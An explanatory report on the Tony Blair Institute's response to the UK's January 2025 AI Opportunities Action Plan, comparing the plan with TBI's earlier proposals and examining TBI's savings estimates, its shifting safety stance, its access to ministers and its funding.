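# The Tony Blair Institute's response to the UK AI Opportunities Action Plan

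## What is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and what is the Tony Blair Institute?

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations to the UK government on how the country should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote them at ministers' request. The government published them with its reply on 13 January 2025. The recommendations range from supercomputers and scholarships to how public bodies buy software.

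The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a think tank and consultancy that Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, founded in 2016. When the Action Plan appeared, Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party, welcomed it in an article for TBI. They wrote that it included many measures they had long advocated, and they pressed the government to deliver it urgently.

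### How the Action Plan came about

Labour returned to power in July 2024 after fourteen years in opposition. Heywood (2025), in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities*, written for the law firm Taylor Wessing, recounts that the outgoing Conservative government had chosen not to legislate on AI and had left each sector's regulators to handle the risks. The new ministers wanted a plan for growth, and on 26 July Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), appointed Clifford to write one. DSIT also set up an AI Opportunities Unit to carry out the recommendations. Clifford was due to deliver them that September, according to the UK government's press release, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*. The government published the plan in January 2025.

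Clifford already knew Whitehall well. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research, and had co-led the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. He had also co-founded Entrepreneur First, which the technology news site DIGIT called a "tech talent investment company".

Clifford's terms of reference, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), contained four questions: how the UK could build a globally competitive AI sector, how AI could raise productivity, how government could use AI to serve citizens, and how to strengthen what adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure and procurement. The government labelled his report independent, although he reported to the minister, Kyle, and officials from Kyle's department, DSIT, helped him prepare the text. The same officials were to help him identify and address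 conflicts of interest, which were a real prospect because his company invests in start-ups.

### The three parts of the plan

In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford (2025) called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet". He acknowledged that nobody can know what AI will look like in a decade, but thought the risks of investing too little were much greater than those of investing too much. The UK would still gain from using existing systems if progress slowed, but if progress continued and the UK had no stake in advanced AI, others might make the decisions about it.

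The plan's three parts contain thirty recommendations on the foundations of AI (infrastructure, data, people and regulation), nineteen on adoption, and one on what Clifford called homegrown AI.

Infrastructure comes first, and most of it is about compute, the computing power that trains AI models and then runs them. Compute comes from data centres full of accelerators, specialised chips (usually graphics processors) that do the calculations. Clifford argued that the UK needed a mix of three kinds, which differ in who controls the machines and where they stand:

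- Sovereign compute belongs to the public sector, or the public sector decides who uses it. The state can direct it to national priorities, give it to academics and start-ups, and keep critical services running if the market fails. Clifford expected this to be the smallest share.
- Domestic compute stands in the UK, but private companies own and operate it. The gains are jobs, investment and economic security.
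- International compute stands abroad, and British researchers reach it through agreements with friendly countries or bodies such as the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, Europe's shared supercomputing programme.

The main sovereign resource is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded AI supercomputers for researchers and small firms. At the time it consisted of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Clifford recommended expanding it at least 20-fold by 2030, starting within six months. He also called for programme directors who could give large amounts of compute to a few important projects.

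Two assumptions in Clifford's footnotes help show how big a promise that is. The first is that by 2030 each pound spent on graphics processors will buy eight times as much calculation, so 20 times the capacity would cost only about two and a half times as much in chips. The second is that the need for compute grows fourfold every year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years, so an AIRR with 20 times the capacity would fall further behind the largest commercial systems. Clifford used the phrase "run to stand still", and his stated aim was a fairly modest resource that could train multiple AI models a year and keep research up to date.

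He left out supercomputing for science outside AI, including whether Britain should have an exascale machine, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. He asked the government to settle the matter as soon as possible.

The main proposal for domestic compute was the AI Growth Zone, an area where the government speeds up planning approval and power supply for AI data centres. Clifford reasoned that investment would go to the countries that supplied developers with land and electricity quickly. He suggested post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which have spare energy capacity, and proposed Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a possible pilot.

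The plan's data proposals build on the National Data Library, the government's programme for making public-sector data available to researchers and firms. Clifford wanted the programme to quickly identify at least five high-impact public datasets, weighing economic and social value against privacy, national security and public trust. He also wanted government to decide what new data to collect, and to offer data and compute together to attract researchers and start-ups.

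The rest of the first part covers talent and regulation. Clifford wanted tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, a scholarship scheme on the scale of the Rhodes, beginning with 100 students, and a government team to headhunt a few elite researchers. He urged continued support for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025). He also called for reform of the copyright rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works that AI developers rely on for training, to make them "at least as competitive" as the EU's. His most radical proposal on regulation was that, if existing regulators did too little to promote innovation, ministers should consider a central body with power to license trials of AI products, overriding sector rules.

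The second part is mainly about public services. Clifford complained that good uses of AI existed in government but stayed small and isolated. To fix this, he proposed a method called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". In the scan stage, each of the government's five missions (its headline goals, such as economic growth) gets an AI lead who looks for problems the technology might solve, while a central team keeps track of what AI can do. In the pilot stage, officials build a prototype or buy one through a simplified process, evaluate it and publish the results. Funding starts small, and bureaucratic controls increase only as the sums do. A scaling service with central funding then spreads successful pilots to other organisations. As an example of buying at scale, Clifford cited a £21 million NHS fund for diagnostic AI, which went to twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts.

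He also proposed "sector champions" to encourage private firms to adopt AI, and said the economy could gain £400 billion by 2030. That figure warrants some caution because it comes from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK.

The plan's third part is the most interventionist. Clifford argued that the market alone would not pay for a new challenger to the leading AI companies within two or three years, and that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise the country's stake in the most advanced AI. The unit could invest directly in companies and form joint ventures. It could also offer data centre sites, valuable public datasets, help recruiting from abroad and links to the national security agencies. In return, the UK would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over how the technology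 is governed. He modelled the unit on Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, state agencies that set out to build chosen industries.

### What the government agreed to

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the Action Plan with a promise to put "the full weight of the British state" behind it. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) committed the government to taking forward all the recommendations. He contrasted this with the approach of the previous government, which he said had concentrated on safety and left the rest to the market. He also brought Clifford into Downing Street. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) set out an unpaid role advising ministers on implementation and reporting to both the prime minister and Kyle.

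The UK government gave its detailed answers in a separate document, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "government response". Ministers fully agreed to 47 recommendations and partially agreed to two: a copyright-cleared dataset of British media for licensing abroad, and changes to the visa system to attract graduates of top AI universities. They gave no verdict on copyright reform and pointed to a consultation already under way.

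"Agree" covered very different degrees of commitment, as the answers to the main recommendations show.

| Recommendation | Government's answer in January 2025 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the AIRR at least 20-fold by 2030 | Agreed; a new supercomputer would at least double capacity | Site, suppliers and a long-term compute strategy |
| AI Growth Zones | Agreed; the first at Culham, starting at 100 megawatts with plans for 500 | A private partner for Culham and a process for choosing other sites |
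| At least five public datasets | Agreed; DSIT would "explore" how to do it | Which datasets, and how the National Data Library would work |
| Scan, Pilot, Scale | Agreed; successful pilots would be the first priority | Most of the procurement and scaling arrangements |
| UK Sovereign AI | Agreed; a new "function" would partner with AI companies | Its form and further details, due by spring 2025 |

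The government gave the same answer, word for word, to all six recommendations on the National Data Library. Its reply on UK Sovereign AI was also narrower than the proposal, listing four kinds of help for companies but leaving out direct investment, which came first on Clifford's list. Kyle was bolder in a written statement to Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). He promised a team with the agility of the Vaccines Task Force, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and said it would use every tool at the government's disposal.

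Funding was the largest gap. The UK government did not give a cost for the new supercomputer. DSIT first had to start work on a business case, which the Treasury requires to justify a public project's costs and benefits before funding it. Clifford had asked for a 10-year investment commitment on AI infrastructure, but DSIT offered a 10-year "roadmap". Ministers left the AI Safety Institute's budget, and extra money for its research grants, to the Spending Review due in spring 2025, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. They also wanted departments to work out before the review what AI expertise their regulators needed, and said they would keep developing their policy response to the plan as part of preparations for the review. The large sums in the announcements were private investment in data centres, which the government put at more than £25 billion since the election.

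Heywood judged that the response played down risk and focused on the positive. It did contain one significant promise on safety: DSIT would consult on legislation covering the most powerful AI models, and the government intended to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

### The Tony Blair Institute

Blair was prime minister from 1997 to 2007. He created TBI by merging several organisations he had set up after leaving office, including a charity that advised African governments. He is its executive chairman and the sole member of the company, and he takes no pay, according to TBI's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025). TBI employed an average of 786 people in 2024, was present in more than 40 countries and had a turnover of $161.3 million, up from $145.3 million in 2023.

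The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) is both a think tank and a consultancy. It publishes papers on what governments should do, advises political leaders directly, and places teams in their countries to help carry out reforms. Government contracts and private donors fund the consultancy work. TBI counted 122 active projects in 2024, more than 90 per cent of which involved what it called technology-driven support at the highest levels of government. Its central thesis, the "Reimagined State", is that the 20th-century model of government no longer works and that leaders must rebuild it for the age of AI.

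In Britain its best-known work on technology is a series of joint reports by Blair and Hague called "A New National Purpose". The partnership was notable because Hague had been Blair's direct opponent as Conservative leader from 1997 to 2001, facing him every week in the House of Commons. Hague later served as foreign secretary. Phillips, in *S&T*, a newsletter by one of the first report's co-authors, compared the report for foreign readers to one written jointly by Barack Obama and Mitt Romney.

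*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, February 2023) argued that Britain would decline unless it reorganised the state around science and technology, and that this would take a consensus able to "survive any change of government". Its cross-party authorship was part of that argument. The second report, *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (Blair and Hague, June 2023), was about AI and came out a little over a year before Kyle commissioned Clifford. William Hague's *Publications* page lists seven reports in the series. Four came out before the Action Plan, including those on biotechnology (January 2024) and robotics (October 2024). The other three, on AI in science, biosecurity and quantum technology, came out after it.

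## What did the institute welcome in the plan, and how much of it had it already proposed?

TBI responded to the Action Plan with a short article in The Times on 12 January 2025, the day before the government published the plan. TBI republished the article on its website and appears to have issued nothing else on the plan that week.

Blair and Hague (2025), in *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*, began with how fast AI was advancing. In the previous year, OpenAI had released models that could plan and reason, and Google DeepMind had built systems that solve hard mathematical problems and predict how drugs interact with proteins. They expected even faster progress in 2025 and cited three executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year. Elon Musk planned to sell humanoid robots from 2026, and Jensen Huang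 of the chipmaker Nvidia saw a "multitrillion-dollar opportunity" in self-driving vehicles. The article did not mention that all three had a commercial interest in these forecasts.

Blair and Hague then noted that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chips, South Korea was setting up a national AI computing centre, and the Emirati firm G42 was building data centres with American hardware. They wrote that Britain had lost much of a year. They credited Rishi Sunak for the AI Safety Institute and Starmer for the Regulatory Innovation Office, but said the general election and tight budgets had slowed everything down. They saw Clifford's plan as the chance to "get back on track", praised Starmer for commissioning and endorsing it, and finished with demands about money and delivery.

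The institute welcomed four measures in particular: the 20-fold expansion of the AIRR, new high-value public datasets, the scholarship programme, and regulatory sandboxes for robotics. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply.

All four come from the first part of the plan, on the foundations of AI. Blair and Hague did not mention AI Growth Zones or UK Sovereign AI, or discuss any of the nineteen recommendations on adoption, although they referred generally to AI's potential to transform public services. This is surprising, because TBI had made its largest claims about AI in that area. Its support for the adoption proposals has to be inferred from its other papers. A later commentary, TBI's *Ensuring a Whole of Government Approach to Delivering UK AI Opportunities*, backed the plan's overall vision and warned that some transparency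 amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill would overburden AI developers.

### Earlier proposals and the plan's recommendations

Blair and Hague claimed that the plan included "many of the kinds of measures" they had been advocating. Their June 2023 report on AI and the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) allow a fairly detailed check of that claim. The institute wrote the second with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients including the NHS.

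| Earlier proposal | Closest recommendation in the Action Plan | How close |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 accelerators for the AIRR instead of 3,000 (2023, repeated in 2024) | Expand the AIRR's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030 | Same aim, different measure |
| Exascale computing within a year, renting time if necessary (2023) | None; Clifford left exascale outside his review | Missing |
| A separate body to finance costly datasets, starting with a public call for ideas (2023) | Finance new datasets; the National Data Library to run open calls for proposals | Close, but without the separate body |
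| Fellowships to retrain other scientists in AI, and AI researchers in other fields (2023) | 15 fellowships for specialists in other sectors who want to learn AI | Close, in one direction only |
| Prize-style funding challenges for AI-powered robotics (2023) | Sandboxes for products such as drones, robots and autonomous vehicles | Same field, different tool |
| An Advanced Procurement Agency (2023, repeated in 2024) | Faster buying, with few controls on small pilots | Same complaint, no agency |
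| An "AI Mission Control" in Number 10 (2024) | An AI lead for each government mission, with support from DSIT | Weaker centre |
| Pay for government AI specialists of at least 75 per cent of the market rate (2024) | The same benchmark | Almost identical |
| A "Bezos mandate" for government data (2024) | Consider an approach like Bezos's at Amazon | Very close, but optional |

The last row concerns a rule from Amazon, where Jeff Bezos ordered every team to make its data and functions available through standard software interfaces so that any other team could build on them. TBI wanted to impose the same rule on every government department. Clifford suggested that government could do something similar, and that private companies might then connect their own tools to official services such as planning applications.

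The article's claim holds up, mostly because the words "kinds of" qualify it. The two reports contain clear forerunners of the compute and data measures that Blair and Hague praised, and looser forerunners of the scholarship and robotics measures. In 2023 Blair and Hague had asked for more undergraduate and PhD training in AI, with better stipends, but had not proposed a flagship scholarship. For robotics, they had wanted research money, whereas the plan offers help with regulation.

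The plan is also more cautious about institutions. The Advanced Procurement Agency would have had its own programme managers, who could buy risky early-stage products, test them in public services and accept frequent failure. Clifford wanted existing departments to improve how they buy. In 2023 Blair and Hague had called for winding down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, because it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". Clifford asked the government only to consider the Turing Institute's "full potential".

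Neither report recommended anything like AI Growth Zones or UK Sovereign AI, two of the plan's biggest ideas. Both reports used the word "sovereign" when arguing that the state should understand, control or build some of the AI it relies on. But Clifford's UK Sovereign AI is mainly a way to give the country a stake in private companies.

### Why tenfold and 20-fold are not comparable

At first sight Clifford's target for the AIRR is twice as ambitious as TBI's. But the two multiples start from different places.

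In March 2023 the Future of Compute Review, a government-commissioned study, proposed building a national AI research resource with 3,000 accelerator chips. Blair and Hague wanted 30,000, ten times the number in that proposal. They argued that 3,000 was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train a single model, so 30,000 would roughly match that training run.

Clifford's baseline was the AIRR in January 2025, with its Bristol and Cambridge machines, although he gave no figure for its capacity. The increase was in computing capacity, and much of it would come from better chips.

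TBI's request was arguably more demanding than Clifford's, because it aimed to get a public resource close to the frontier quickly. TBI wanted its tenfold increase "in the shortest possible timeframe", as it put it in 2024, while Clifford gave the government until 2030 to deliver a 20-fold increase. Blair and Hague wrote in 2023 that the compute behind leading models was doubling about every six months, which matches the fourfold annual growth Clifford assumed. At this rate, a tenfold increase covers about 20 months of growth and a 20-fold increase about 26 months.

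They were also further apart on exascale than they appear in the table. The government of the day planned to reach exascale by 2026. Blair and Hague objected that this would let the whole British state train about one GPT-4-scale model, four years after OpenAI had done so. They thought the country needed extra resources on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, and proposed diverting money from other major projects, whereas Clifford did not cost his plan.

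### The AI-enabled state and the £200 billion

TBI's 2024 report with Faculty is the best guide to the institute's views on AI in public services. It described a "doom loop" in which costs rise, pay and investment fall behind, skilled staff leave and backlogs grow. TBI proposed rebuilding government around AI. By 2030 every citizen could have a digital assistant that finds the services they qualify for and fills in most of the forms. Officials would have AI helpers for casework and procurement. Ministers would test policies on a "National Policy Twin", a simulation that draws on data from across government.

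The 2024 report also proposed uses for existing tools, such as clearing the backlog of new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. TBI calculated that if AI helped officials to prioritise cases and make 30 per cent more decisions a month, the backlog would disappear in ten months, at an extra processing cost of less than £100,000. A footnote shows that this sum covers only the charge for running GPT-4, about 10p a claim, and not the cost of installing the system or checking its work.

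The figure that got the most attention was much larger. In a press release, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024), the claim was that government could save "up to" that amount if it properly embraced AI. The calculation was simple:

1. Public-sector staff, excluding local government, cost £176.2 billion in 2022/23.
2. The Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit, had estimated that AI could automate about a third of tasks. A third of the pay bill is roughly £58 billion a year.
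3. TBI assumed that the gains would build up between 2025 and 2029, and adjusted for inflation. This gave £199.7 billion over five years, or about £40 billion a year.
4. Against this it set costs of up to £9.2 billion, about half of it for compute and most of the rest for linking data and building tools.

The £40 billion a year is the figure before costs, although TBI described it as what remained after them. Subtracting costs leaves about £38 billion. This error matters little compared with the problems with the second step.

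The most serious question is what the "third of tasks" refers to. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder, better, faster, stronger* describes the estimate as covering the civil service, and adds that such estimates are notoriously difficult to make accurately. TBI applied it to a much larger workforce that includes doctors and nurses. TBI also wrote in one chapter of the report that AI could replace a third of "routine" tasks, and in another that it could automate a third of all tasks. If the first version is right, a third of the whole pay bill is too high a figure. The same report cited an estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, that generative AI in public-sector jobs would bring benefits of £24 billion a year, less than half of TBI's £58 billion.

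Saving time also doesn't necessarily save money. If a civil servant finishes a task in half the time, the Treasury saves nothing unless the department employs fewer people or would otherwise have hired more. The report mostly called the £200 billion a productivity gain, which is defensible, but "save government £200 billion" is a stronger claim.

Two months later, in July 2024, TBI published lower numbers. It estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. If ministers chose to cut staff accordingly, the net saving would be £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next. TBI's estimate of the cash government could save each year in the late 2020s was therefore about a quarter of the annual figure it had publicised in May. TBI acknowledged "an element of speculation" in the new analysis and was more open about what such savings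 would involve. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce* described a workforce smaller by about a sixth, or around a million people.

Most public criticism of the July work concerned its method. Card explains in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* that TBI started with a database of about 20,000 work tasks. Asking experts to judge each one would have been impractical, so the researchers had GPT-4 decide which tasks AI could do. Card found this odd because TBI had dismissed an earlier OpenAI study, which used both GPT-4 and human judges, partly because such models are "mysterious". The linguist Emily Bender was harsher and compared the exercise to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, according to *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study*. *The Tony Blair Institute did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results* (2024) reported TBI's reply that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT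 for the results" and had built on academic papers and empirical research.

These objections do not apply to the £200 billion, which did not depend on GPT-4's judgement. A more relevant criticism came later, though it was not specifically about TBI. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reported on a briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The institute's researchers found that most studies of AI in the public sector measured time or cost and ignored the quality of services. They also raised concerns about industry's involvement in the research and about estimates that leave out lifetime costs. TBI did include running costs, but it valued the gains only as staff time, and its co-author, Faculty, sells the kind of system the report recommends.

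The government's own estimate was no more cautious. Ministers have used a figure of £45 billion a year, and DSIT told a parliamentary committee that this assumed AI could automate all routine tasks and a tenth of the others, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Clifford did not use TBI's £200 billion figure in the Action Plan. His adoption proposals depend on whether pilots work and spread, which is a sounder basis than either figure.

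### The safety proposals

TBI's response to the plan differs most clearly from its earlier work on safety. In June 2023, Blair and Hague treated the opportunities and dangers of AI as parts of one programme. They listed the possibility of AI systems smarter than humans seizing "ultimate control", and much of their report was about preventing such outcomes.

Blair and Hague's main proposal was a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. It would test advanced models, look for ways to understand and contain them, and research designs that might be easier to control. It would also advise governments on how close very powerful systems were, and could help coordinate a slowdown. They thought it needed a technical leader, the freedom to hire outside civil service rules and enough money to work at the frontier. They gave DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference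 point. Other countries could join, and Sentinel would eventually become the "brain" of an international regulator.

They added several rules:

- Britain should set up its own AI regulator alongside Sentinel in the medium term.
- Laboratories should report training runs above a compute threshold, for example the amount used for GPT-4. Blair and Hague left open whether this should be compulsory.
- Companies that rent out very large amounts of compute should check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
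- Researchers who wanted more of the AIRR's compute should face more outside scrutiny.

Blair and Hague wanted Britain to have fewer rules than the EU, with a small, expert regulator for the most serious risks.

The January 2025 article keeps only one part of this, the credit to Sunak for the AI Safety Institute. In 2023 Blair and Hague also warned that highly capable AI agents might "prove too dangerous" to develop, and suggested that governments discuss an international ban. But in 2025 they quoted Altman's forecast about agents as a reason to hurry.

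There are innocent explanations for the omission. A newspaper article has little room, and this one was about a plan for economic opportunities. The AI Safety Institute was also doing much of Sentinel's job by then, testing advanced models and recruiting technical staff. But it was not a regulator, and its creation did not bring in reporting of training runs or checks on customers. Blair and Hague could have pointed out that the plan lacked both.

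Clifford wrote more about safety than the article did. In Recommendation 23, on the AI Safety Institute, he asked for more research on testing models and on society's resilience to AI. He called the Safety Institute the first of its kind to test frontier models before their release. He also wanted the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate these models, and to ensure that any new rules preserved the trust the Safety Institute had built with developers. This is much less than the 2023 programme, but it keeps open the question of regulation, which the article did not discuss.

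### How other organisations received the plan

TBI was one of many organisations to welcome the plan. The IET, the engineers' professional body, reported in *Industry reacts to the government's AI action plan* that technology and engineering firms reacted mostly positively, although many pointed to risks and challenges. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noted a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Blair and Hague's writing shows the same change between 2023 and 2025.

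Researchers tended to attach conditions to their support. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Louis Barson of the Institute of Physics welcomed the ambition but stressed that it depended on people with the right skills, including physicists. Rogoyski (2025), in *The UK government wants to unleash AI's huge potential*, also supported the plan but warned about its implications for safety and privacy. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, was less enthusiastic. It argued that growth and productivity are only "means to a better society", and quoted Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute on how AI in public services would affect people.

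Blair and Hague's response was among the most enthusiastic. They worried only that Whitehall would fail to carry out the plan, and had no reservations about its contents or whom it might affect.

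## Did the institute help to shape the plan it welcomed?

Clifford drew on TBI's work for at least one recommendation, and cited it. TBI also had close access to the ministers and officials responsible for the plan, and one of its advisers joined DSIT about two months before publication. The evidence for any wider influence on the text is mostly circumstantial.

### Similar ideas and familiar people

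Journalists were linking Blair to Labour's AI policy before Clifford had finished his review. In August 2024, Clarke (2024), writing for Politico, described "a tight knot of Blairite ministers" carrying forward his vision of AI in government. The article opened with TBI's annual conference, held five days after the general election, where Blair said there was "only one game changer", the technological revolution. Kyle announced Clifford's appointment less than three weeks after the conference.

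Two days after the plan came out, Tom McTague made the argument more directly in UnHerd (2025), a news and opinion site. He judged that the government was about a year behind TBI, which had already called for more AI in public services and a national platform for analysing health data. He also listed former Blair aides whom Starmer had brought back, including Jonathan Powell as national security adviser and Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington.

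This is weak evidence about the plan, because McTague did not connect any of these people to Clifford's review. One of the measures McTague mentioned, AI Growth Zones, appears in neither of the two TBI reports that come closest to the plan. TBI wanted far more public compute, but the Future of Compute Review had proposed a national resource first. TBI's proposals and the plan may also be similar because people who read the same research and talk to the same companies often reach the same conclusions.

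### Footnote 16

Only one of the plan's 19 footnotes, the sixteenth, names TBI. It supports Recommendation 36, on hiring AI specialists from outside government, and cites *Governing in the Age of AI*, the May 2024 report by TBI and Faculty. In that report, TBI asked the government to pay its AI specialists at least 75 per cent of the market rate. Clifford used the same figure, so he very probably got it from TBI.

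The footnote is the strongest evidence that TBI's work affected the plan, but it covers only part of one recommendation. TBI may also have influenced parts of the plan that don't credit it. Recommendation 44 suggests copying Jeff Bezos's rule on sharing data at Amazon, as the same TBI report had proposed, and Clifford gave no source for it. But the rule is famous in the software industry, and Clifford, as an investor in start-ups, would not have needed TBI to hear of it.

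Clifford also cited other organisations with an agenda besides TBI. He cited the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, on the cost and complexity of visas, and a report on Google's impact as evidence of the economic gains from AI.

### Access to ministers

Kyle's relationship with TBI began before he was in government. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an investigation for the website openDemocracy, reported that TBI paid for Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, to attend its science and technology policy programme in Brussels in 2023. He had also been an adviser in Blair's second term as prime minister.

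Geoghegan and Bulman (2025), in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, used freedom of information requests to find out what happened after the election. In a private meeting, Blair told Kyle that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth" than AI. He stressed the importance of the National Data Library and encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, an Oxford research company funded by one of TBI's main donors. Geoghegan and Bulman do not date the meeting, so it may have come after Clifford had finished. Labour had also already put the library in its 2024 manifesto, though TBI staff had advised the party in opposition and may have influenced it then.

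The clearest document is a May 2025 email in which Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the library and attached the institute's "initial scoping work". A minister was putting TBI's material directly into the policy process. But he sent the email four months after the plan came out, so it is evidence about how the government carried out the plan.

Health policy is a fuller example of how TBI's proposals could reach government. In May 2024 TBI called for a "single front door" to NHS data and for a body outside the NHS to host the data, with the government keeping control. Less than two months after the election, a senior health official met Charlotte Refsum, TBI's director of health policy, and asked her to help design a public consultation on patient data. Refsum then joined an official working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year NHS plan, and the finished plan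 contained both of TBI's ideas. Geoghegan and Bulman found no similar series of events for the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

TBI seems to have known what was in the Action Plan before the public did. Blair and Hague welcomed the plan, citing specific measures in it, the day before it was published. Governments routinely brief likely supporters and journalists before a big announcement, so the early welcome probably reflects the government's media planning more than any role TBI had in the drafting.

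The government told Geoghegan and Bulman that it engaged with a "wide range of stakeholders" when developing policy, and that it publishes details of ministers' outside meetings every quarter.

### The adviser inside DSIT

The most serious evidence concerns Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser at TBI. He co-wrote Blair and Hague's 2023 report on AI, which had four authors. *Westgarth, Tom*, a page on the bibliography site ICTlogy, also credits him and two others with the report in footnote 16. In November 2024 he began an 11-month secondment (a temporary posting) at DSIT, and TBI paid his salary throughout.

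Accounts of what Westgarth did there differ. Shone's article opens with the claim that a TBI employee had described on his LinkedIn page a "key role in drafting" the plan. But the passages openDemocracy quotes from Westgarth's profile describe "delivering" the plan, which normally means carrying it out, and giving "strategic steer across a range of AI Action Plan priorities". "Drafting" is Shone's word, and the quoted passages do not support it. Geoghegan and Bulman had reported the secondment six months earlier and wrote that Westgarth joined the small team "working on" the plan, which could mean drafting it or carrying it out.

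The dates help to narrow down what he could have done.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July to 3 September 2024 | Clifford's official term as lead reviewer |
| October 2024 | An employee of Faculty begins a four-month secondment at DSIT |
| 15 October 2024 | Date on which someone consulted the TBI report for footnote 16 |
| November 2024 | Westgarth joins DSIT |
| 3 December 2024 | Latest date on which someone consulted a source for the footnotes |
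| 13 January 2025 | The government publishes the plan and its response |

Westgarth was not yet at DSIT when someone looked up his report for the plan, so his secondment does not explain the citation. But work on the text continued after he arrived. The reference for a trial of AI marking in schools dates from December, three months after Clifford's term formally ended. Westgarth was therefore in the department while officials were finishing the plan and, presumably, writing the government's 50 answers to it. He could have contributed to either, but the answers would have been the more natural job for someone working in DSIT, because the recommendations were formally Clifford's.

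TBI replied to openDemocracy that Westgarth's secondment was "public knowledge" and that he had announced it at the time. This answers a charge of secrecy but doesn't explain what he worked on. A government spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and said the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, said staff from TBI and the Ellison Institute should not be helping to write technology policy at all. He wanted a strategy built on British open-source software.

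The Faculty secondee's time at DSIT overlapped with the same period, but less is known about that person's work. The government declined to say what the secondee did there, and Faculty did not respond to openDemocracy. Faculty had already lent Kyle a staff member for one day a week during the 2024 election campaign, a donation Labour valued at £36,000. It is unclear whether that staff member was also the DSIT secondee.

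### Moves after the plan

Several other people have moved between TBI and government, but too late to have affected the plan from their new jobs. Laura Gilbert, who founded the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, left in January 2025. Shone writes that TBI hired a senior civil servant and sent them straight back to their old department. Gilbert told openDemocracy that the secondment came from the Ellison Institute and was meant to help her team move into DSIT. A speaker biography from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body, also lists the Ellison Institute as her employer, with one day a week at TBI and another at DSIT. She later became TBI's head of AI.

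Kirsty Innes, a former TBI director, became a special adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in September 2025, according to Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*. Liam Wilkinson moved from head of AI incubation at DSIT to an engineering job at TBI in April 2026. *DSIT: business appointment rules advice 2026* barred Wilkinson from lobbying the government for a year but allowed contact about TBI's work "on matters aligned with government policy", which is a generous exception because TBI supports much of the government's AI policy.

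It is hard to tell how unusual any of this is. In January 2026 an MP asked which organisations had seconded staff to central government since the election. Turley (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, replied for the government that it could not publish the names because so few people were involved that individuals could be identified.

### Who pays the institute

Critics worry about TBI's access partly because of its funding. Since 2021, the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the American software and cloud company Oracle, has given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI. The Brazilian news agency Agência Pública breaks this down into $130 million given between 2021 and 2023 and $218 million pledged since.

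Oracle has a large financial interest in British policy. It has earned £1.1 billion from the UK public sector since the start of 2022, according to figures from the procurement analysts Tussell, which Geoghegan and Bulman cite. In August 2024 TBI said there were "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing Oracle system, and called using a rival system from Palantir "a controversial option". Geoghegan and Bulman's investigation drew on interviews with 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymous. A former senior adviser said that Oracle and TBI were "inseparable" on technology policy. The article did not suggest that anyone had broken the law.

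TBI replied that the two were separate entities and that it did not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was "no conflict of interest" and that donations were ringfenced. Oracle and Ellison's foundation did not comment.

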